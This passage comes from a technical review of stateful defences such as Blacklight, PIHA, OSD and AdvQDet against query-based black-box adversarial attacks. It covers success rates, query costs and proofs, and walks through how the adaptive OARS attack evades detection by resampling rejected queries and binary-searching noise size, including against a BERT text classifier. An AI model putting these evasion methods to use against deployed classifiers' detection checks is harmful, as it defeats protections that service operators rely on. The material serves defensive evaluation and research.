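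In the first configuration, a success rate of 0% means only that the defence flagged every attack at least once before it succeeded. The third configuration shows what happens when the attacker keeps going after being flagged, as Blacklight, PIHA and IIoT-SDA allow.

### Carrying on and adapting

Against Blacklight, every standard attack had a 0% success rate on every dataset. The table shows how the same attacks did with resampling alone and with full OARS. Brackets show the average number of queries per successful attack.

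| Attack | CIFAR-10, resampling only | CIFAR-10, full OARS | ImageNet, resampling only | ImageNet, full OARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES (targeted) | 0% | 99% (1,540) | 0% | 100% (10,551) |
| Square | 0% | 93% (218) | 0% | 84% (173) |
| HSJA (targeted) | 0% | 82% (1,615) | 0% | 50% (27,620) |
| QEBA (targeted) | 0% | 98% (1,294) | 0% | 50% (37,924) |
| SurFree | 79% (48) | 81% (145) | 71% (204) | 93% (1,006) |
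| Boundary | 7% (682) | 98% (3,302) | 28% (1,024) | 38% (4,262) |

On CIFAR-10, NES goes from 0% to 0% to 99%, so persistence alone doesn't help it at its default noise. SurFree goes from 0% to 79% to 81%, and almost all of that gain comes from continuing after a rejection. The last two points are two pictures out of 100, which could easily be chance. That last step also raised the average attack from 48 queries to 145, and the increase is close to the 100 queries that one search takes with SurFree's settings (five steps of 20).

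Hiding Blacklight's similarity threshold would presumably not fix it, because an attacker using SurFree with resampling never measures the threshold. Even with the threshold perfectly hidden, the attack would presumably succeed on about four in five CIFAR-10 pictures if Blacklight still openly rejected queries.

Feng and colleagues suggest that some attacks do well with resampling alone because they use random search, and the results against PIHA mostly fit. On CIFAR-10, Square's success rate rose from 29% as a standard attack to 90% with resampling and 99% with full OARS, while Boundary's rose from 0% to 80% and then 90%. SurFree needed only resampling to succeed on every ImageNet and CelebaHQ picture. The attacks that estimate gradients mostly needed the adapt stage. On CIFAR-10, resampling raised NES from 0% to only 2% and left HSJA at 0%, but full OARS raised them to 83% and 76%. The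 main exception is NES on CelebaHQ, where its success rate was 39% as a standard attack and 74% with resampling.

IIoT-SDA was weak even against unadapted attacks. The standard SurFree attack succeeded on 91% of the programs and Square on 57%. With full OARS, five of the six attacks reached at least 97%, while Boundary reached only 30%. An attack counted as successful if the classifier mislabelled the altered grid of bytes. A real attacker would also need the altered bytes to run as a program, so these figures probably overstate the practical danger.

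Query blinding usually hurt the attacker. For example, adding it to resampling cut SurFree's success rate against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 from 79% to 4%.

None of the five configurations tests adaptation without resampling, so they can't show how much resampling still contributes once the attacker has found a good noise size. Resampling may add little at that point, because the search aims for a setting at which the defence rejects at most a few percent of queries.

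### Which success rate to look at

With 100 inputs, a measured rate near 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Feng and colleagues repeated the full OARS attacks on Blacklight with 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and no attack's success rate changed by more than four points. The rates ranged from 83% for SurFree to 99% for Boundary. Random variation in which pictures were chosen therefore explains little of the CIFAR-10 result.

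An attacker can pick the attack that works best, so a defence's exposure is closer to the highest success rate in its column than to the average. By that measure Blacklight, PIHA and IIoT-SDA all failed, because on every dataset at least one attack against each of them succeeded on 99% or more of the inputs.

The available attacks depend on what the service returns, though, because NES and Square need class probabilities. If the service returns only the predicted class, the highest attack success rate against Blacklight is 98% on CIFAR-10 and 93% on ImageNet. If the attacker also needs a particular wrong class, the highest rate on ImageNet falls to 50%, for HSJA and QEBA, and a successful attack takes tens of thousands of queries. This is the most favourable result for Blacklight in the set, but under the same restrictions QEBA reached 98% on CIFAR-10 and 93% on CelebaHQ.

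The fairest way to measure Blacklight's effect is to compare the 50% with the success rate of the same OARS attack on an undefended model. The ordinary attack isn't quite the right baseline, because changing the noise and step sizes can improve an attack even when there is nothing to evade. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li and colleagues (a different group from Blacklight's designers) ran the ordinary versions on undefended ImageNet classifiers, where HSJA succeeded on 100% of pictures and QEBA on only 53%. By that comparison, Blacklight seems to have stopped about half of the HSJA attacks but almost none of the QEBA attacks. Yet the OARS version of QEBA reached 96% on ImageNet even against PIHA. *AdvQDet* reports success rates of 99% or 100% for the OARS versions of all six attacks on undefended models, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Against this baseline, Blacklight does have some effect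 on ImageNet, most clearly on Boundary.

### What an attack costs

NES needs about 900 queries on CIFAR-10 with no defence and about 1,500 against Blacklight, counting both the searches and the rejected queries. Feng and colleagues calculated that the extra queries cost less than a dollar at the $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 that services such as Clarifai, Google and Microsoft then charged. The largest extra cost they found was about $18, for targeted HSJA on ImageNet. The undefended runs in *Query Provenance Analysis* support that figure. HSJA took 13,237 queries in those runs, about 14,400 fewer than against Blacklight, a difference of $14 to $22 at the same prices.

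These averages leave out failed attacks, which can be expensive. HSJA fails on half of the ImageNet pictures. If the attacker lets every failure run to the 100,000-query limit, each success takes about 128,000 queries on average, or $128 to $191. An attacker who gave up sooner on unpromising pictures would pay less. SurFree fails on only 7% of the pictures, so the same calculation gives about 8,500 queries per success, or $9 to $13. An operator who wants to know whether cost will deter attackers should do this calculation for the attack that suits the attackers best. With Blacklight, the cost will be low unless they need a targeted attack and get only hard labels.

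The main resource an attacker uses up against OSD is accounts. Feng and colleagues ran the two-account test first and then the standard attacks, switching to a new account after each ban. Every attack succeeded on at least 98% of the CIFAR-10 images.

| Attack | Queries | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 67 | 2 |
| SurFree | 146 | 3 |
| Boundary | 680 | 14 |
| NES | 861 | 18 |
| QEBA | 948 | 19 |
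| HSJA | 1,063 | 21 |

The figures include the test itself. Each account gets roughly 50 answers, so the number of accounts is close to the number of queries divided by 50. Chen and colleagues had set OSD's threshold to flag 0.1% of the training pictures if they were streamed in random order, and they expected an attacker to need hundreds of accounts. Verifying every customer's identity might still make 21 accounts hard to obtain, but any service would find it difficult to stop an attacker from getting two or three.

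*AdvQDet* also tests the OARS versions of six attacks against OSD on CIFAR-10, this time with one store for all users and a different threshold. Four of the attacks succeeded on every picture, SurFree on 65% and NES on 53%. So a global store makes OSD somewhat harder to beat, but only for some attacks.

### A preliminary test on text

Blacklight's designers reported that it also protects text classifiers and detected every attack by TextFooler, a method that replaces words with synonyms. TextFooler first deletes one word at a time to see which words matter most to the classifier, then tries synonyms for those. Its queries are nearly identical, so a similarity test catches them easily. Feng and colleagues confirmed this on 100 texts with a classifier based on the language model BERT, where Blacklight cut TextFooler's success rate from 100% to 0%.

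They then used OARS to find how many edits a query needed to pass, and succeeded on 78% of the texts. The attack changed 20% of the words on average, which is a lot for text meant to read like the original. A person might well notice the changes or take a different meaning from the text. The test shows that the defence's decisions leak usable information for text as well as images. It is much weaker evidence that an attacker can produce convincing adversarial text, because it had no equivalent of the perturbation budget that limits changes to an image.

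### Later measurements of the same defences

Three later papers give OARS success rates against Blacklight, and two of them also cover PIHA. All three propose new defences and use the old ones for comparison, so none of the measurements comes from a disinterested party.

*Query Provenance Analysis*, by Li and colleagues, reports the most quoted averages, in which OARS succeeded 77.63% of the time against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. These are probably not new evidence, because the two averages draw on 36 results for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebaHQ that all match those of Feng and colleagues to the percentage point. Fresh runs on randomly chosen pictures would almost never match so closely. The PIHA average is the mean of Feng and colleagues' 18 image results.

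The Blacklight average also includes six new results on MNIST (handwritten digits) with a perturbation budget of 0.1. These average 60% and lower the overall figure from 83.5%. Much of the drop comes from the dataset, since the ordinary attacks averaged only 77.5% on MNIST with no defence. NES is an exception, as it succeeded on 40% of the digits without a defence and on 2% against Blacklight. Boundary, HSJA and SurFree each lost six points or less.

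*AdvQDet* and Lee et al. both report new measurements. The table compares them with the original measurements for full OARS against Blacklight. A dash means nobody ran the attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: Feng | CIFAR-10: *AdvQDet* | CIFAR-10: Lee | ImageNet: Feng | ImageNet: *AdvQDet* | ImageNet: Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 97% | – | 100% | 89% | – |
| Square | 93% | 98% | – | 84% | 83% | – |
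| HSJA | 82% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 93% | 35% |
| QEBA | 98% | 98% | – | 50% | 73% | – |
| SurFree | 81% | 92% | – | 93% | 87% | – |
| Boundary | 98% | 100% | 0% | 38% | 37% | 55% |

*AdvQDet* reports attack success rates of 37% to 100% against Blacklight and 39% to 100% against PIHA, measured on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and 100 ImageNet pictures. Its average for PIHA over the two datasets is 86%, close to the 85% in Feng and colleagues' results. The results for individual attacks differ more, with NES on ImageNet succeeding against PIHA on 55% of the pictures in *AdvQDet* but 92% in Feng and colleagues' results.

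The two papers' results for Blacklight differ most for HSJA and QEBA on ImageNet. Feng and colleagues ran both as targeted attacks. *AdvQDet* does not distinguish between targeted and untargeted attacks, but its OARS version of HSJA took only about 1,900 queries on an undefended ImageNet classifier. The ordinary targeted attack took 13,237, so *AdvQDet*'s attacks were probably untargeted. Feng and colleagues ran Boundary as an untargeted attack, and the two papers' rates for it are almost the same.

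Detecting an attack early does not always stop it. In the same experiments, Blacklight first flagged the OARS version of HSJA after an average of seven queries on CIFAR-10, but the attack still succeeded on every picture.

### Why one set of results is so much lower

Lee and colleagues attacked only 20 images per dataset, so their ImageNet success rates come from 7 successes with HSJA and 11 with Boundary. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 15% to 59% for HSJA and from 32% to 77% for Boundary. Feng and colleagues' rates of 50% and 38% fall inside these intervals, so the two sets of results are compatible on ImageNet, and only the difference on CIFAR-10 needs explaining.

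If HSJA's true success rate were 82%, as Feng and colleagues measured, the probability of 20 failures in a row would be about one in a thousand trillion, so chance can't explain the result. It is also strange that OARS did worse on CIFAR-10, which has smaller pictures and fewer classes and was usually the easier dataset in the other tests.

Lee and colleagues stopped each attack after 50,000 queries, half the usual limit. The lower limit probably isn't the main reason either. The successful Boundary attacks on ImageNet took 41,073 queries on average, with a standard deviation of 2,128. If the failed attacks had needed only a few more queries, some of the successful ones should have finished just under the limit, and the spread would have been wider.

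The noise does not seem to be at fault either. Lee and colleagues' attacker used noise with a root-mean-square size of about 3.8 colour units, the level that OARS settled on for HSJA on CIFAR-10. The smallest radius that Feng and colleagues tried was 1.0 spread over 3,072 colour values, or about 4.6 units per value. With slightly less noise, Lee and colleagues' attacker should have got slightly better gradient estimates.

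The most likely explanation is that Lee and colleagues' underlying attacks were weaker or had a harder goal. With no defence at all, they needed 20,000 to 24,000 queries for HSJA and 30,000 to 35,000 for Boundary. In the undefended runs in *Query Provenance Analysis*, HSJA took 1,246 queries on CIFAR-10 and 13,237 on ImageNet, while Boundary took 605 and 6,468. A much smaller perturbation budget or an inefficient implementation could produce such a gap. Lee and colleagues define success by a fixed budget but do not give its value. They also attacked a different CIFAR-10 classifier, a small network with 85% accuracy compared with 92% for Feng and colleagues' classifier, though a less accurate network would not normally be harder to fool.

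Choices of this kind can change a result greatly. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues found that the ordinary Square attack succeeded 1% of the time against one newer defence under the $\ell_2$ norm and 32.5% under $\ell_\infty$. The 0% on CIFAR-10 is hard to interpret without a stated budget, and it comes from only 20 pictures. Two separate groups, each testing at least 1,000 pictures, got results that contradict it. An operator who runs Blacklight on small pictures should assume that OARS will usually succeed.

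## Tightening the rejection rule and what it costs

OARS defeats Blacklight, and none of the four simple repairs that Feng and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 stopped it. They tried a stricter similarity threshold, different fingerprint settings, a different hash, and two defences at once.

### A stricter threshold

Blacklight normally rejects a query if more than 25 of its 50 codes match a stored fingerprint. Its designers, Li and colleagues, proposed lowering this threshold to 15 if attackers began to use larger perturbation budgets. The change mostly helped against ordinary attacks. With a budget of 0.2, four times the usual one, it raised the detection rate from 40% to 95% for Boundary but left it at 40% for HSJA. It also raised the false positive rate from almost zero to 0.74%.

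Feng and colleagues tested the same change against OARS, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 on their scale. Every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The lowest success rate at the default threshold was 81%, so the change may have stopped some attacks. The false positive rate, measured on about a million small photographs, rose from 0.2% to 0.9%.

A service with a million ordinary queries a day would therefore wrongly reject 9,000 of them instead of 2,000. The rejections would also be of little use for finding attackers. Twenty SurFree attacks of 145 queries each make 2,900 queries, so even if the service rejected all of them, most of the day's rejected queries would come from innocent customers.

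The stricter threshold looked much better against attacks that didn't adapt to it. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) concludes more generally that researchers need an adaptive attacker to measure this kind of trade-off reliably.

A formula from Li and colleagues helps to show how little the stricter threshold demands of the attacker. Suppose a picture has $N$ segments and the attacker's noise changes $D$ of them. If a fingerprint holds $S$ codes and the defence rejects a query with more than $T$ matches, the chance of rejection is at most

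$$\sum_{k=T+1}^{\min(S,\,N-D)} \frac{\binom{N-D}{k}\binom{D}{S-k}}{\binom{N}{S}}$$

This is the probability that more than $T$ of $S$ randomly drawn segments are unchanged. Li and colleagues found that the real rejection rates on CIFAR-10 stayed close to this limit. The table applies this limit to a CIFAR-10 picture, using the earlier rough estimate of how many segments a given amount of noise leaves unchanged.

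| Average change per colour value, out of 255 | Segments unchanged | Rejected at 0.5 ($T = 25$) | Rejected at 0.7 ($T = 15$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 50% | 44% | over 99% |
| 2.2 | 40% | 6% | 90% |
| 2.9 | 30% | 0.1% | 43% |
| 3.9 | 20% | under 0.1% | 3% |
| 5.4 | 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

An attacker who tolerates a 5% rejection rate needs an average change of about 2.3 units at the default threshold and 3.7 at the stricter one. Even the smallest noise in the NES search is about 10 units, which would easily pass either threshold.

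The attacker doesn't need to know that the threshold has changed, because the binary search finds the new limit. Feng and colleagues plotted the distances between attack queries at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the distances grew with the threshold. Changing the threshold every day wouldn't help much, since one search for the noise size takes about 200 queries.

### Other settings and other hashes

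Feng and colleagues next changed the width of Blacklight's colour bins (normally 50 units) and the length of its sliding window (normally 20 values). Each time, they reset the threshold to keep the false positive rate at 0.2%. The table shows the success rates of the OARS attacks.

| Attack | Default | Bins of 20 | Bins of 100 | Windows of 10 | Windows of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 97% | 97% | 96% | 98% |
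| Square | 93% | 93% | 94% | 93% | 97% |
| HSJA | 82% | 88% | 89% | 85% | 91% |
| QEBA | 86% | 100% | 96% | 95% | 100% |
| SurFree | 81% | 99% | 81% | 80% | 97% |
| Boundary | 98% | 94% | 99% | 99% | 89% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because QEBA's rate against the default settings is 86% here but was 98% in the main experiment. SurFree's rise from 81% to 97% or more is probably real. Narrower bins and longer windows both make a fingerprint easier to change, which helps the attacker.

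Wider bins and shorter windows let more of the fingerprint survive the attacker's noise, which should have helped the defence. But they also make unrelated pictures look more alike, so the operator must require more matches to keep the false positive rate at 0.2%. In these tests the two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out.

Feng and colleagues also replaced Blacklight's fingerprint with two established image hashes, PHash and Facebook's PDQ. The OARS version of NES succeeded on 99% and 96% of the pictures, respectively. This is a little surprising, because both hashes should be good at ignoring random noise on individual colour values, which is mostly fine detail. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye explain in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2022) that both hashes keep a picture's broad patterns and discard its fine detail, so blurring or resizing the picture barely changes the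 hash.

A defence can reject more queries by counting more distant hashes as similar, but the false positives soon become unmanageable. Jain and colleagues studied using such hashes to find known illegal images in private messages. PDQ produces a 256-bit hash, and the system flags a picture if its hash differs from a stored one by no more than a set number of bits. With 100,000 stored pictures, their estimates imply that PDQ wrongly flags about 0.2% of ordinary pictures at a limit of 70 bits, 3% at 85 and 36% at 90. Even at 90 bits, a change of about 0.10 per colour value hid 73% of the stored pictures. Their attacker could read the hash, which an OARS attacker can't, but the small gap between a usable limit and a useless one affects any defence that relies on PDQ.

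### Two defences at once

Blacklight and PIHA measure similarity in different ways, so one might reject a query that the other accepts. Feng and colleagues ran them together on CIFAR-10, and OARS still succeeded on 63% to 95% of the images.

| Attack | Blacklight alone | PIHA alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 83% | 81% |
| Square | 93% | 99% | 95% |
| HSJA | 82% | 76% | 67% |
| QEBA | 98% | 95% | 91% |
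| SurFree | 81% | 67% | 63% |
| Boundary | 98% | 90% | 89% |

For each attack, the combination did about as well as the better of the two defences alone. The largest improvement was nine percentage points, against HSJA, which could be due to chance with 100 pictures.

The attacker sees only whether the service answers, and it answers only if both defences accept the query. If Blacklight rejects a share $c_1(\theta)$ of queries at noise size $\theta$ and PIHA rejects a share $c_2(\theta)$, the combined rejection rate $c(\theta)$ satisfies

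$$\max(c_1, c_2) \;\leq\; c(\theta) \;\leq\; c_1 + c_2$$

With more noise, each defence rejects less often, so the pair does too. The attacker can run the same binary search without knowing there are two defences. The search finds roughly the noise size that the stricter defence requires, and the other defence adds little.

The same inequality applies to false positives. If each defence wrongly rejects 0.2% of ordinary queries, the pair wrongly rejects between 0.2% and 0.4%. The operator could instead reject a query only when both defences flag it. This would reduce false positives, but the attacker would then only need to get past the weaker defence. A combination would be much stronger than its members only if the changes needed to get past one defence made it harder to get past the other, or if getting past both made the answers useless to the attacker. Neither seems to be true of Blacklight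 and PIHA.

### What the theory proves

Hooda and colleagues tried to derive the trade-off between detection and false positives mathematically. In their model, the defence turns each picture $x$ into features $H(x)$ and flags a query whose features lie within a distance $\tau$ of those of a stored one. They make three main assumptions:

- The attacker takes an ordinary picture and adds normally distributed noise $\delta$, with standard deviation $\beta$, to each of its $d$ colour values.
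- Two ordinary pictures are a distance $M_D$ apart on average.
- The extractor stretches or shrinks distances only within fixed limits, so that for every pair of pictures

$$K_L\|x_1 - x_2\| \;\leq\; \|H(x_1) - H(x_2)\| \;\leq\; K_U\|x_1 - x_2\|$$

Let $\alpha^{det}$ be the probability that the defence flags the noisy copy, and $\alpha^{fp}$ the probability that it mistakes two ordinary pictures for similar ones. The theorem depends on a length $R$:

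$$R = \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M_D}{1-\alpha^{fp}}$$

The detection rate can't exceed the probability that the noise is no longer than $R$:

$$\alpha^{det} \leq P(\|\delta\| \leq R) = \frac{\gamma(d/2,\; R^2/2\beta^2)}{\Gamma(d/2)}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\gamma$ its lower incomplete version.

If the defence flags the noisy copy, the noise can't be longer than $\tau/K_L$. Any two ordinary pictures closer than $\tau/K_U$ cause a false positive. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, then shows that $\tau$ is at most $K_U M_D/(1-\alpha^{fp})$. Substituting this into the limit on the noise completes the proof.

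The threshold $\tau$ doesn't appear in the theorem, so for a given extractor, noise size and false positive rate, no choice of $\tau$ can raise detection above a fixed limit. The extractor affects this limit only through the ratio $K_U/K_L$, and a larger ratio raises it. This makes some sense, since a good extractor should exaggerate the differences between unrelated pictures and play down those that an attacker introduces.

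Hooda and colleagues estimated the ratio by comparing 10,000 ImageNet pictures with noisy copies. PIHA seemed to have a larger ratio than Blacklight, and it also detected more noisy copies at the same false positive rate. But in Feng and colleagues' ImageNet tests, five of the six OARS attacks succeeded more often against PIHA than against Blacklight. Those tests used each defence's default threshold rather than equal false positive rates, so the comparison is rough. Still, good detection of random noise is not enough to predict how a defence will do against the full attack.

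The theorem is also too weak to explain why OARS succeeds. The length of the noise is close to $\beta\sqrt{d}$, and $R$ is never smaller than $M_D$, so the ceiling stays near 100% until the noise is about as long as the distance between two unrelated pictures. If unrelated pictures differ by about 0.3 per colour value, $\beta$ would have to be at least 0.3 for the ceiling to drop, while the NES search on CIFAR-10 starts at 0.05. The false positive rate also has little effect in the range that operators care about, since raising it from 0.2% to 0.9% increases $R$ by only 0.7%.

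The assumption about the extractor is also hard to satisfy. Any continuous extractor that compresses 3,072 values into 256, as OSD's does, must give some different pictures the same features, so $K_L$ is zero and the theorem sets no limit. The extractors in Blacklight and PIHA aren't continuous, as Hooda and colleagues acknowledge.

Their toy defence, which rounds each colour value and flags only exact matches, gives a much sharper result once a slip in the proof is corrected. The published version uses the probability that noise pushes every value out of its bin, but a single value is enough to avoid a match. The published limit is still true, but for a whole picture it is practically 100%. The corrected limit is

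$$\alpha^{det} \leq 1 - \left(1 - \big(2\Phi(0.5/\beta) - 1\big)^{d}\right)(1 - \alpha^{fp})$$

With 3,072 values and few false positives, this falls from 99.8% to about 7% as the noise widens from 0.1 to 0.15 of a bin. No real defence is so easy to evade. Blacklight, for example, needs only about half of its codes to match.

The general theorem also covers only one pair of pictures at a time, whereas a service compares each query with its whole store. If the store holds a million unrelated pictures and the comparisons are independent, a false positive rate of 0.2% per query allows only about two false matches per billion pairs. Jain and colleagues found that, at PDQ's strictest setting, the false positive rate rose from about 0.1% with 100,000 stored pictures to 0.59% with 500,000.

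The better evidence for the trade-off therefore comes from Hooda and colleagues' experiment, which varied the noise and the threshold. On ImageNet, both extractors did badly once the noise exceeded 0.01, the value at which Feng and colleagues start their NES search on that dataset.

### How far ordinary traffic lets the threshold move

All of these repairs are meant to force the attacker to add so much noise that the answers become useless. But the attacker sees each rejection, so it can find the smallest amount of noise that passes and stay just above it. The defence also checks each query separately, so a thousand queries that each fall just short of a collision will all pass. The operator can raise the required amount only until too many ordinary customers' pictures collide. For Blacklight on CIFAR-10, false positives more than quadrupled while OARS was still succeeding on most pictures.

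This argument doesn't prove that every threshold must fail. Lee and colleagues' coarser test, with bins 80 units wide, stopped both of their OARS attacks on all 20 ImageNet pictures. They chose settings that catch more attacks but also produce more false positives, and added a second check to clear innocent users. Feng and colleagues' version, with bins 100 units wide, had to keep false positives at 0.2%, and OARS succeeded on 81% to 99% of the pictures. The datasets differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but the difference in results is what we would expect from the trade-off.

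How strict an operator can be depends on what customers normally send. Lee and colleagues gave Blacklight 100 sequences of 50 stills from camera feeds. It flagged all 100 sequences with its default settings for CIFAR-10, and 96 with those for ImageNet. After they tuned it for overall accuracy, it flagged none of the stills but caught only 53 of 100 attack sequences on CIFAR-10 and 41 on ImageNet, even though the attacks did not use OARS. A service that classifies camera footage would have to loosen Blacklight before using it.

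A service whose customers rarely send similar pictures could set a stricter threshold than 0.7. The operator can find the strictest threshold customers would tolerate by replaying logged queries at several thresholds, with the store as full as it gets in normal use. The operator can then run OARS against the defence at that threshold.

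## Making the similarity test harder to evade

The theorem from Hooda and colleagues implies that no threshold can make up for a poor feature extractor, so the extractor is the natural part to improve. Ready-made image hashes did no better than Blacklight's own, but those hashes were not designed to withstand an attacker who deliberately adds noise. Two groups have since built similarity tests to do so. Both want a test so tolerant of changes that any query different enough to evade it is too distorted to help the attack.

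### An encoder trained on attacked pictures

The first of these systems, AdvQDet, turns each picture into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers, and compares embeddings instead of hashes. OSD also used an encoder, but a small one that worked only on CIFAR-10. AdvQDet builds on CLIP, a much larger model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP's image encoder cuts a picture into patches and converts each patch to a vector. AdvQDet adds 20 vectors to this input and trains only those, on ImageNet, leaving CLIP's own weights unchanged.

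For each training step they took a batch of $N = 1{,}024$ photographs and made two altered copies of each, by random cropping, recolouring and similar edits. If $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the embeddings of two copies of the same photograph, the clean contrastive loss is

$$\ell_{clean} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The loss is small when a copy resembles its partner much more than it resembles copies of other photographs. The temperature $\tau$ controls how heavily the loss penalises resemblance to the most similar of those other copies.

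For example, a batch of two photographs gives four copies. If $\tau$ is 0.5 and one copy has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner, 0.3 and 0.2 to the copies of the other photograph, and 1 to itself, the fraction is 6.05/16.75, or 0.36, and the loss is 1.02. If the similarity to the partner drops to 0.5, the fraction falls to 0.20 and the loss rises to 1.60, so training pushes the two copies back together.

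The adversarial contrastive loss uses the same formula on attacked copies. The designers changed each copy by up to 8 of the 255 colour steps, using five steps of a white-box gradient attack, presumably one that drives the two embeddings apart. The total loss weights the two halves equally:

$$\ell = \alpha\,\ell_{clean} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{adv}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

No term compares a clean copy of an image with an attacked one, although many attacks begin with the original image followed by a changed version. The results below suggest that the encoder handles this case anyway.

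AdvQDet keeps the embeddings of all users' queries in one global store and flags a query if its cosine similarity to any stored embedding exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 0.95 for the two datasets of small images and 0.90 for the three datasets of large images. These correspond to angles of about 18 and 26 degrees, so the test is stricter for large images.

A million embeddings take up about 2 gigabytes, the same as a million Blacklight fingerprints. The designers compared one query with a million embeddings in 2.6 milliseconds at half precision on a single graphics card. They call these requirements manageable for a service with a million users, but in their storage estimate they assume 100 queries per user, which makes 100 million embeddings and 95 gigabytes. Comparing a query directly with all of them would take about a quarter of a second if the time grows in proportion, plus the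 time to run the encoder. A busy service would need one of the approximate search tools that the designers recommend.

### Results against ordinary and adaptive attacks

Seven ordinary attacks on five datasets all had a success rate of 0% against AdvQDet, which first flagged them after 2.66 queries on average. Blacklight needed 27, mostly because it was slow to flag the Boundary attack on large pictures. On ImageNet, it took 238 queries to flag that attack, while AdvQDet took three. AdvQDet's extra vectors were trained only on ImageNet, so the results on the other four datasets also show that the encoder works on pictures it wasn't trained on. In a smaller test, AdvQDet flagged an attack on image-captioning models within three queries.

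The OARS versions of six attacks did no better, all with a success rate of 0% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. AdvQDet first flagged them after 2.94 queries on average. The difference from Blacklight was largest for the OARS version of NES on CIFAR-10, which sent about 600 queries before Blacklight flagged one, while AdvQDet flagged the third.

AdvQDet's 0% attack success rate was measured against attacks that could continue after detection, at least in the OARS experiments. In those experiments, HSJA beat Blacklight on CIFAR-10 although Blacklight flagged it after about seven queries, so attacks must have continued after being flagged, until they succeeded or reached 100,000 queries. The 0% would mean little if every flagged attack had been counted as a failure.

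It's less clear that the encoder explains the whole result. AdvQDet's designers say that it responds to a suspected attack by returning the stored answer to a similar earlier query. If they used this response in the OARS experiments, the attacker had no explicit rejections to learn from, and the result reflects the response as well as the similarity test.

Ali and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment, running the OARS version of Square against AdvQDet on 200 ImageNet pictures with 700 queries per picture. The attack never succeeded, even after four restarts with new random seeds. In the first run, AdvQDet flagged 99.57% of the queries, or 697 out of 700.

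### Why constant detection starves the search

AdvQDet succeeds because it keeps flagging nearly every query, not just because it detects attacks early. Blacklight also detected HSJA early, at seven queries, but still failed to stop it. Ali and colleagues report that only the first three queries escaped AdvQDet, and that OARS had already used them to work out how many squares to paint.

The binary search in OARS needs both acceptances and rejections. On CIFAR-10, for example, it searches for NES's noise size between 0.05 and 0.5. If the defence rejects the whole first batch, at 0.275, the search moves up to 0.3875, then to 0.4438, and keeps moving up with each rejected batch. After ten steps and 200 rejected queries, it has ruled out everything up to 0.4996 and returns the untested upper limit of 0.5. Noise that strong hides most of a picture, so even if the defence accepted the next queries,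 the answers would be of little use.

Resampling can't make up for this. At a collision rate of 99.57%, the attacker would need about 11,700 queries to get the 50 answers for a single gradient estimate. Under Feng and colleagues' retry limits, the attacker would usually get no answers.

The encoder may have a further advantage over pixel comparisons. Noisy copies of a picture are farther from each other than from the original in colour values, but the same needn't be true of their embeddings. Two copies with different noise patterns can look like the same grainy photograph, and their embeddings can be closer to each other than to the clean original's. That would explain why AdvQDet flagged the NES version on the third query. If the designers kept Feng and colleagues' settings, the attack began with noise of 0.275, nearly nine times the largest change used in training.

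The evidence for constant detection comes from one attack. *AdvQDet* reports when each of the other five attacks was first detected, but not the share of later queries that were flagged. Still, none of the five succeeded on any of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures or 100 ImageNet pictures, which would be hard to explain if many useful queries had got through. Given these sample sizes, the true success rate of each attack is probably below 0.3% on CIFAR-10 and 3% on ImageNet.

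### An attacker who knows the encoder

CLIP is public, so an attacker could download it and practise on it. *AdvQDet* tests two such attackers on ImageNet. The first has CLIP's image encoder but not the 20 trained vectors. After each step of the ordinary attack, it uses the local encoder to take ten gradient steps that make the next query's embedding less similar to the earlier ones. The second attacker does the same with an exact copy of the trained encoder, but still has only black-box access to the classifier.

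The first attacker's queries stayed well above the similarity threshold throughout the 50 plotted. The second attacker lowered the similarity slightly, but AdvQDet still flagged the attack within five queries. Training a larger number of extra vectors made evasion harder for both attackers.

These tests are weaker evidence than the OARS results, because the designers counted one flagged query as a detection and reported no attack success rates. They say the second attacker needed roughly 100 times as many queries to converge, which implies that at least some of the attacks did converge. The ordinary Square attack takes about 108 queries on an undefended ImageNet classifier, so a hundredfold increase would mean about 11,000 queries, or $11 to $16 at the prices Feng and colleagues quoted. An operator who relies on AdvQDet should keep the trained vectors secret.

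### The missing false positive rate

*AdvQDet* does not measure how often its detector flags ordinary customers. It defines the false positive rate and argues that the rate should be low, since natural pictures are well spread out while an attack's queries cluster together. It also plots the average similarity of ordinary ImageNet pictures, which is clearly lower than that of attack queries. But the average is a poor guide to the false positive rate. A customer's picture is flagged if it has just one close match in a store of millions, so the rate depends on the rare, very similar pairs.

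CLIP learned to group pictures that would have similar captions, and the further training pulls together pictures that differ in cropping and colour. Both make the encoder less sensitive to an attacker's changes, but could also make two customers' photographs of the same kind of object look like copies. Ali and colleagues later found very high false positive rates on traffic signs, and also defeated the detector with a different kind of attack.

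Without AdvQDet's false positive rate, we can't tell how much it improves on the trade-off that caused the stricter versions of Blacklight to fail. Its success could come partly from a better encoder and partly from a threshold that flags too many legitimate queries for a real service to use. A detector that flagged every query would also reduce OARS's success rate to 0%. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to set AdvQDet and Blacklight to the same false positive rate on the same traffic and attack both.

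### How a fast similarity test can be fooled

AdvQDet uses a single test designed to be both tolerant and accurate. Lee and colleagues instead use a coarse test that they expect to make mistakes, then a second test to correct them. They chose this approach partly because of a weakness in how defences like Blacklight measure similarity.

A designer usually has some demanding notion of similarity in mind. Lee and colleagues take it to be the smallest distance between any small piece of one picture and any small piece of the other:

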